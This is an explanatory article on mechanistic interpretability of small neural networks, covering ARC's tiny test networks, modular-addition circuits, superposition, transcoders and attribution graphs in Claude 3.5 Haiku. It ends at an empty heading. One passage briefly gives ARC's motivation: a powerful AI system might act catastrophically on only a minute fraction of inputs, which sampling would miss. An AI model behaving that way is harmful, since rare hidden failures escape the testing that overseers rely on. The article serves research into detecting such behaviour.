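# Mechanistic interpretability of small neural networks: what has been explained, what remains qualitative, and how estimation methods could make explanations quantitative

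## What does it mean to understand a neural network from its weights?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the program does well at some task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Anyone who has the finished network can read every weight and work out exactly what the network will do with any one input, but that is far from understanding how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have a complete description of a trained image classifier, yet nobody the two of them knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog.

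Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse engineering software, where a programmer works back from compiled machine code to readable source code. Researchers disagree about what would count as success. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network with broad knowledge of the world is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from a shorter description, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

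### A network with ten weights

A very small network is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released as test cases for explaining a network completely. The network takes two numbers, first x₀ and then x₁, and has to output the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers is the smaller one.

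The network has two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Here the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

Take x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2.

- **First step.** A has a weight of +1 on the incoming number and B has −1. So A = ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 and B = ReLU(−0.5) = 0.
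- **Second step.** The second number arrives, with the same weights as before, and each neuron also receives both activations from the first step. A puts −1 on its own old activation and +1 on B's; B does the same with its own and A's. So A = ReLU(−0.5 + 0 + 2) = 1.5 and B = ReLU(0.5 − 0 − 2) = 0.
- **Output.** The network computes a score for each position: A − B = 1.5 for the first and B − A = −1.5 for the second. The higher score wins, so the answer is "first", and 0.5 is indeed the smaller number.

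That makes ten weights: two on the incoming number, four between the neurons, four from the neurons to the scores.

The same reasoning works for any inputs x₀ and x₁, not just 0.5 and 2. After the first step, A holds ReLU(x₀) and B holds ReLU(−x₀), and A minus B always equals x₀. After the second step, A holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the two scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The first score is larger exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. This proves, without running the network, that it is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

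A network's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer. It is defined relative to an input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. For this family of networks, ARC uses standard Gaussian inputs, so each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Training usually uses a finer measure, the loss. One common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, after the scores are converted into probabilities. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5 put a probability of about 0.95 on "first", for a loss of about 0.05. If the two numbers had been 0.5 and 0.6, the answer would still have been right, but the scores would have been 0.1 and −0.1 and the loss about 0.60. A random network's weights still have their random starting values. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which produces a trained network.

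The example is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step and carrying its activations forward. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, arranges its neurons in layers. Each layer has its own weights and feeds only the next layer. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in a text. Its attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and its MLP layers process each position separately.

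### Features and circuits

Researchers developed this style of reverse-engineering on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and proposed two units of study that the field still uses.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. In the ten-weight network, the combination A − B represents the difference between the two input numbers, since it equals x₁ − x₀ for every input. Neither neuron represents this difference alone, because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

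A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that researchers think performs a particular computation. The best-known early example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of these neurons, and found a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive weights trace a curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. The researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand using only this understanding, and it behaved much like the original. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

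Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the approach to transformers in December 2021. They began with the simplest ones they could build, which had at most two layers and no MLP layers. By comparison, the language model GPT-3 has 96 layers. The researchers left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

The word "feature" has since taken on several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single neurons, for directions and for the nodes of a circuit. This is partly because of neurons like one that Olah and colleagues described, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such cases persuaded many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field, including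 Cammarata, misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable after all. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### True descriptions that leave the accuracy open

Olah and colleagues acknowledged a worry that this kind of work is "too qualitative", and answered that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They also pointed out that claims about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics. However, such claims cover much less than the behaviour of the whole network.

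A larger network from ARC's *AlgZoo* shows the difference between a qualitative and a quantitative account. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights. Given ten numbers, it finds the position of the second-largest 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out from the weights that one neuron stores the largest number before the current one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. This account is informative and, up to small approximations, true, but it is qualitative. It would be equally true of a network that was right 80% of the time. A quantitative account would use the same weights to derive an accuracy of 95.3%, or close to it.

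Suppose the four weights between the neurons in the ten-weight network are +c and −c, for some positive number c, instead of +1 and −1. The same algebra as before gives scores of x₁ − c·x₀ for "first" and c·x₀ − x₁ for "second". The description "a larger second number favours the answer 'first', and a larger first number favours the answer 'second'" is true for every positive c, but it leaves out the value of c, which affects how often the network is right. The network is always right at c = 1, but at c = ½ it is wrong whenever x₁ falls between x₀/2 and x₀. With x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.8, for instance, the scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the network wrongly picks the larger number.

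How often does that happen? Plot each pair of numbers as a point in a plane. Standard Gaussian inputs favour no direction from the origin over any other, so only angles matter. The correct boundary, x₁ = x₀, rises at 45°. The network's boundary, x₁ = x₀/2, rises at about 26.6°. The errors fill the two opposite wedges between these lines, each 18.4° wide, which together take up 10.2% of the full circle. In general,

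accuracy = 1 − |45° − arctan(c)| / 180°.

For c = ½ this gives an accuracy of 89.8%. As c shrinks towards zero or grows without limit, the accuracy falls towards 75%. So the description in words fits any accuracy above 75%, up to and including 100%, and one more number from the weights determines which it is. ARC applies the same wedge argument to a trained version of this network and derives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured.

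Accuracy depends on the input distribution as well as on c. If the two numbers always had opposite signs, no input would land in the wedges, and accuracy would be 100% for every positive c.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation of this kind to be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it to compute correct figures. This standard is nearly the opposite of what Lillicrap and Kording asked for. It doesn't require anyone to feel that they understand the network, but anyone can check whether an explanation meets it.

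### What sampling can and cannot measure

There is a much easier way to find a network's accuracy, which is to test it. Draw N inputs at random from the distribution, run the network on each, and take the average. This is sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method, and it sets the standard that any cleverer method has to meet. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between estimate and truth, is

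mean squared error = variance / N,

where the variance measures how much the result differs from one input to the next. For a network that is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Take the network with c = ½ and 1,000 samples. The variance is about 0.092, the mean squared error about 0.000092, and the typical error its square root, roughly one percentage point. Cutting that to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many samples.

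The formula doesn't depend on how the network works or on its size. Testing on a thousand random inputs measures a giant network's accuracy as well as a tiny one's, although each run takes more compute. For most everyday questions about accuracy, it is hard to find a better method than this kind of sampling.

Rare events are the exception, because sampling can easily miss them. ARC's trained two-neuron network errs on about one in 13,000 inputs, so a test on 1,000 inputs will find no errors about 93% of the time. If an event has probability p, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). That chance is about 37% for an event with probability 1/N, and about 90% for one ten times rarer. A small squared error doesn't show that sampling has estimated p well, because guessing zero without running the network has a squared error of only p². Sampling has an expected squared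 error of about p/N, which is smaller than p² only when N exceeds about 1/p.

ARC cares about this because a powerful AI system might do something catastrophic on only a minute fraction of inputs. In ARC's stylised example, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds independently with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take something like 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This method works only if the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, and only knowledge of the network's structure can rule that out.

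*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, sets a rule: never assume that a network's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. The rule makes more sense as a definition of the mechanistic estimate ARC is looking for, which is deduced from the weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. As a statistical rule it is too strict, since random samples are usually representative, as ARC acknowledges.

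### Why small networks are useful test cases

In a network with a few hundred weights, a researcher can look at every one of them. Running such a network on millions of inputs also takes very little compute, so anyone who derives its accuracy from the weights can quickly check how far off the derived figure is. This makes vague or mistaken explanations easy to detect. The networks in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding the one with 432, without success.

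ARC's case for working at this scale is that large language models can easily do the tasks these networks do, so a method that fails on a few hundred parameters has little hope of fully explaining billions. Some of the largest teams have instead moved towards partial understanding that is useful for safety now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes this shift at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports it at Anthropic. A method that works on a tiny network may also not work on a larger one. The wedge argument works because two neurons divide the plane of two inputs into a handful of regions, which a person can check one at a time. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and ARC already considered a region-by-region check an inadequate explanation for a network with 32 parameters.

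## Which small networks have been reverse-engineered?

The best-understood trained network is a small transformer that adds modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 50 and 80, which sum to 130, give 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the network's weights and activations to work out how it does this.

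The transformer has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the others for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

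### Adding by rotating

A clock face adds modulo 12: start at 10, go three hours further, and the hand points to 1. The transformer does something similar on circles with 113 positions. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number, the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers sit around the circle in order. With k = 14, going from one number to the next means moving 14 positions round.

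The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and the computation then takes three steps.

1. The embedding, a table of weights with one row for each input number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
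3. The output weights compute a score for every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Step 3 does not require multiplying activations together, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the correct answer.

Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. Since 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns of 113 plus 22, the number 50 sits 22/113 of the way round, at 70.1°. In the same way 80 sits at 103/113 of a turn, or 328.1°. The cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and the sines are 0.94 and −0.53. Step 2 gives

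cos(w(a + b)) = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79
sin(w(a + b)) = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is exactly where 17 sits on this circle, so 17 gets a score of 1.

The wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as high as the 1 scored by the correct answer, 17. This is because 25 is eight more than 17, and eight steps of 14 positions come to 112, one short of a full turn. A network that relied on this circle alone would need extremely precise weights to separate the two. The trained network adds up scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, 25 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and no other answer gets more than 2.6. The network weights them unequally, but the scores for wrong answers cancel in the same way.

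### How well the account fits

Nanda and colleagues checked the steps separately. The weights from the neurons to the scores should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, and subtracting these patterns leaves under 0.55% of the weights' original size. The neuron activity that these weights pick up should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explain 93% to 98% of its variance. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the final scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

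The researchers also altered the network to test which parts it needed. Assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with the fitted sum of five cosines | 0.000000047 |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 0.00000012 |
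| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

So the ten directions are necessary and sufficient, and the network does slightly better without the rest. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, gave similar results, although each used its own three or four frequencies.

Two of these alterations can track the network during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, and the excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising answers without using the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose, so the network was gradually coming to depend on the circles, even though its test loss hardly moved. The test loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay (a training rule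 that keeps shrinking the weights) removed the memorised answers.

The explanation predicted the form of the scores very well, but Nanda and colleagues chose the five coefficients to fit the network's outputs. They got the losses in the table by running altered versions of the network, and did not derive its accuracy from its weights. They also fitted curves to the activity of the MLP neurons without showing how ReLU produces those curves, a gap that later work on proofs addressed. They could not predict when grokking would occur. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. That account correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", where a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising when training continues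 on too little data.

### The same task, a different algorithm?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers on the same task, addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs the same weight. They argued that only the first network used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. The Clock has to multiply something computed from a by something computed from b. Ordinary attention can do this, but fixed attention can only add.

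The second network seemed to use what they called the Pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle. On a clock face, take the point halfway between 3 and 5. It lies in the direction of 4. The point halfway between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, directly opposite. Both pairs have the same sum modulo 12, namely 8, and in fact every pair that sums to 8 has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10. So the network can read the answer from the line that the midpoint falls on. In symbols, the midpoint is

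cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The angle here is half of what the answer requires. To double it, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The two algorithms then give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because it leaves a single circle unable to distinguish some sums. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a clock, their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that some can distinguish sums that others can't. When Zhong and colleagues left the second network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

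This numerical prediction about individual scores clearly separates the two accounts. When one circle was isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, while the Clock formula explained only about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention ranging from fixed to ordinary, and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention got stronger.

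Zhong and colleagues also found that many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circularity, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged their numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

In 2025 a group mainly at McGill University and the research institute Mila challenged the division into Clocks and Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, across hundreds of trained networks. The input to a neuron, before ReLU, was close to a simple sum:

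cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

Here φ is the neuron's phase, which shifts its waves along. If both waves have the same phase, the neurons' inputs together form the Pizza's disc and cannot form the Clock's circle. Even in the "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the neurons' inputs formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Networks that receive a and b side by side, instead of added together, form a torus, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

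I find this more convincing about the neurons' inputs than about everything after them, because the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the final scores remains.

The "Pizza" network got 0.17 and the "Clock" network 0.85 on a scale from 0, where the right answer's score depends only on the distance between a and b, to 1, where the distance is irrelevant. But if the neurons' inputs are sums in both networks, ReLU performs most of the multiplication, and the 2023 account needs revising where it attributes multiplication to attention heads.

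What carries over from one network to the next, then, is more abstract than a list of frequencies or the job of a particular head. Waves at a few frequencies turn up repeatedly, including in the recurrent networks of *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a rule for how many. If a network adds up m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, they proved that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

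m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a margin of δ = 0.1 and even odds (ρ = 0.5), the formula asks for four frequencies, and for a modulus ten times larger it asks for only six. The choice of margin is arbitrary, so the match with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found is only loose. The logarithmic growth is a firmer prediction, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed it in trained networks across a wide range of moduli.

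### A formula for every score

The most complete account so far is of a simpler network, with no attention and no trained embedding. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights formed a wave with a single frequency and phase φ, and its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. All 11 possible frequencies appeared, with phases spread evenly around the circle.

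To get exact results, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. A neuron's input is the sum of two waves from before. Squaring it and multiplying by the output weight for answer c gives, up to a constant,

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. Adding up all the frequencies then leaves a score, in suitable units, of

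- p/2 − 1 for the right answer, where p is the modulus
- p/4 − 1 for the two false answers 2a and 2b
- −1 for everything else

This formula assumes that a and b differ. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct answer 11 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 16 score 4.75, and the remaining twenty score −1. Unlike a fitted curve, the formula gives every score up to a common scale, so it implies an accuracy of 100% and shows which wrong answers score highest.

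The derivation assumes perfectly balanced neurons and squaring, whereas the trained network had roughly balanced neurons and ReLU. He and colleagues tested whether the choice of function matters by replacing ReLU after training, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, no better than chance, with the unchanged input or its cube. This fits the theory, because ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, and with balanced phases the z parts cancel.

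He and colleagues also explain why each neuron settles on one frequency. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Within a neuron, each frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. Training also moves the output phase closer to twice the input phase. A frequency that starts slightly larger and better aligned than the others therefore increases its lead, so the random starting weights determine which frequency the neuron settles on. He and colleagues proved this for small starting weights and training on all the questions.

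This does not explain why waves appear at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that starting an analysis by splitting the weights into frequencies assumes that frequencies matter, and tries instead to derive them from statistics of the training data. The explanation must depend on the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that a standard theory of how classifiers arrange their classes predicts p − 1 dimensions here, but these networks settle on a two-dimensional circle.

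### A network that checks brackets

Another well-studied transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like )(. It has three layers with two attention heads each and is right on 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

A person might check whether a string of brackets is balanced by reading from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the count never goes below zero and ends at zero. Researchers concluded that the network does nearly the same with proportions. At each position, a head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over the brackets from there to the end, which gives the share that are opening brackets. In a balanced string, this share is exactly one half for the whole string and never more than one half from any later position. In `)(`, the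 last bracket alone has a share of 1, so the string fails. MLP layers convert these shares into pass-or-fail results. Two later heads signal whether the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket, and a third signals whether any position failed.

The researchers tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Scrubbing based on the broad claim about the three later heads preserved 93% of the network's performance, on a scale where 0% is the loss after shuffling its outputs at random. Scrubbing based on a version that also specified how those heads get their information preserved 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced"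 would have a lower loss, about 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse than this because it too often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

The algorithm describes the main parts of the network well, and its failures revealed that one head detects some unbalanced strings that it should have passed under the original account. But nobody has derived the network's 99.99% accuracy from the algorithm. An exact bracket-checking algorithm would always be right, and the explanation doesn't identify which strings this network gets wrong.

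### When networks store more features than they have room for

The remaining case is a set of models built to test a theory. A network might need to keep track of far more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked when it can do so by giving features overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Their model compresses n features into m numbers and then tries to recover them:

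h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features, W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

In the smallest case, there are two features and the network can store only one number. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. There are two sensible solutions.

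The network can store only the first feature. Its best prediction for the second is then always that feature's average, p/2, so the loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Or it can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

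Sharing is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, so features should share only if they are active less than about 57% of the time. Sharing can help because ReLU removes the negative interference. Without ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the best option in this way for different levels of importance and activity, then trained networks at each setting. The trained networks showed the same kind of abrupt switch. The researchers repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. In these cases, a small theory quantitatively predicted what training would produce, although they had to choose the candidate arrangements by hand.

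Larger models held surprises. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The denominator measures how much all the features, including i itself, overlap with that direction. Two features pointing in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three in a triangle get 2/3 each, and five in a pentagon get 2/5 each. As the researchers made the features rarer, the measured values clustered at fractions like these instead of changing smoothly. The researchers explained the shapes afterwards by comparing the arrangement of features to a known problem in physics and chemistry, placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as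 possible. They did not use this comparison to calculate in advance which shape would appear when.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) develops the theory further for many equally important features. It distinguishes networks without overlap, networks that overlap some features and drop others, and networks that represent every feature. All of this work uses artificial data whose features the researchers chose. Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

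## What has been found in language models, and is a qualitative account enough?

Researchers have to find a language model's features before they can trace its circuits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) rejected single neurons as features because too many responded to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron in that study's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Much of the field instead began training a second network to represent the first one's activity in units that are easier to interpret.

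### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x at one point in a network and rewrites it as a much longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + d

E and D are tables of weights, and b and d are lists of adjustable constants. Training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction.

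Suppose three features share two neurons, with directions 120° apart, like the triangle in the toy models. The autoencoder has three entries, each measuring how far x points along one of these directions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back at half their true strength. The method works best when few features are active at once.

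This loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that autoencoders can yield plausible-looking explanations even of random networks.

An autoencoder describes a network's activity at one point but doesn't show how a layer computes its output. A transcoder does more: it receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output, again using only a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. For layer l, with input x(l), the features and the imitated output are

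a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

JumpReLU is like ReLU, except that it outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Writing to several layers shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow. On a prompt about the capital of Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But if the original network builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter chain misdescribes it.

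The Anthropic researchers trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token (a word or word fragment). The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

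### Linking the features

Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with a transcoder and study the resulting model instead, but it is far from an exact substitute. For the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute by adding "error nodes" at every layer, which restore the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

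Patching has another benefit. With attention fixed, the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from one to the other. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. Drawing every contribution as an arrow produces an attribution graph. Such a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. By default this removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

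### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph contains this chain:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
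2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming some capital.
3. The "Texas" and "name a capital" features together activate features that promote the word "Austin".

There is also a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features by hand, then intervened in the original model. Pushing the "Dallas" features below zero weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "name a capital" features, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

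The experiment is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but it doesn't give the probability of "Austin" or the share of such questions the model would answer correctly.

### Addition without a clock

The same method, applied to 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, shows a mechanism very different from the circles in the modular addition networks. One path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the paths combine to give 95.

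Simple arithmetic explains why the model needs features for pairs of digits. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature with a threshold of zero is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general "the sum is 5" feature therefore can't arise in one step.

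The graph correctly identifies which part of the answer will change, but not what it will change to. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, the answer it would get if it added 9 to itself and left the tens digit unchanged. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the "ends in 9" features are suppressed, but the model answered 91.

The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on passages of text alone. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented the pair 6 and 9. Few other topics allow such a check, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels for something like shades of refusal to be much less reliable.

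### What the graphs leave out

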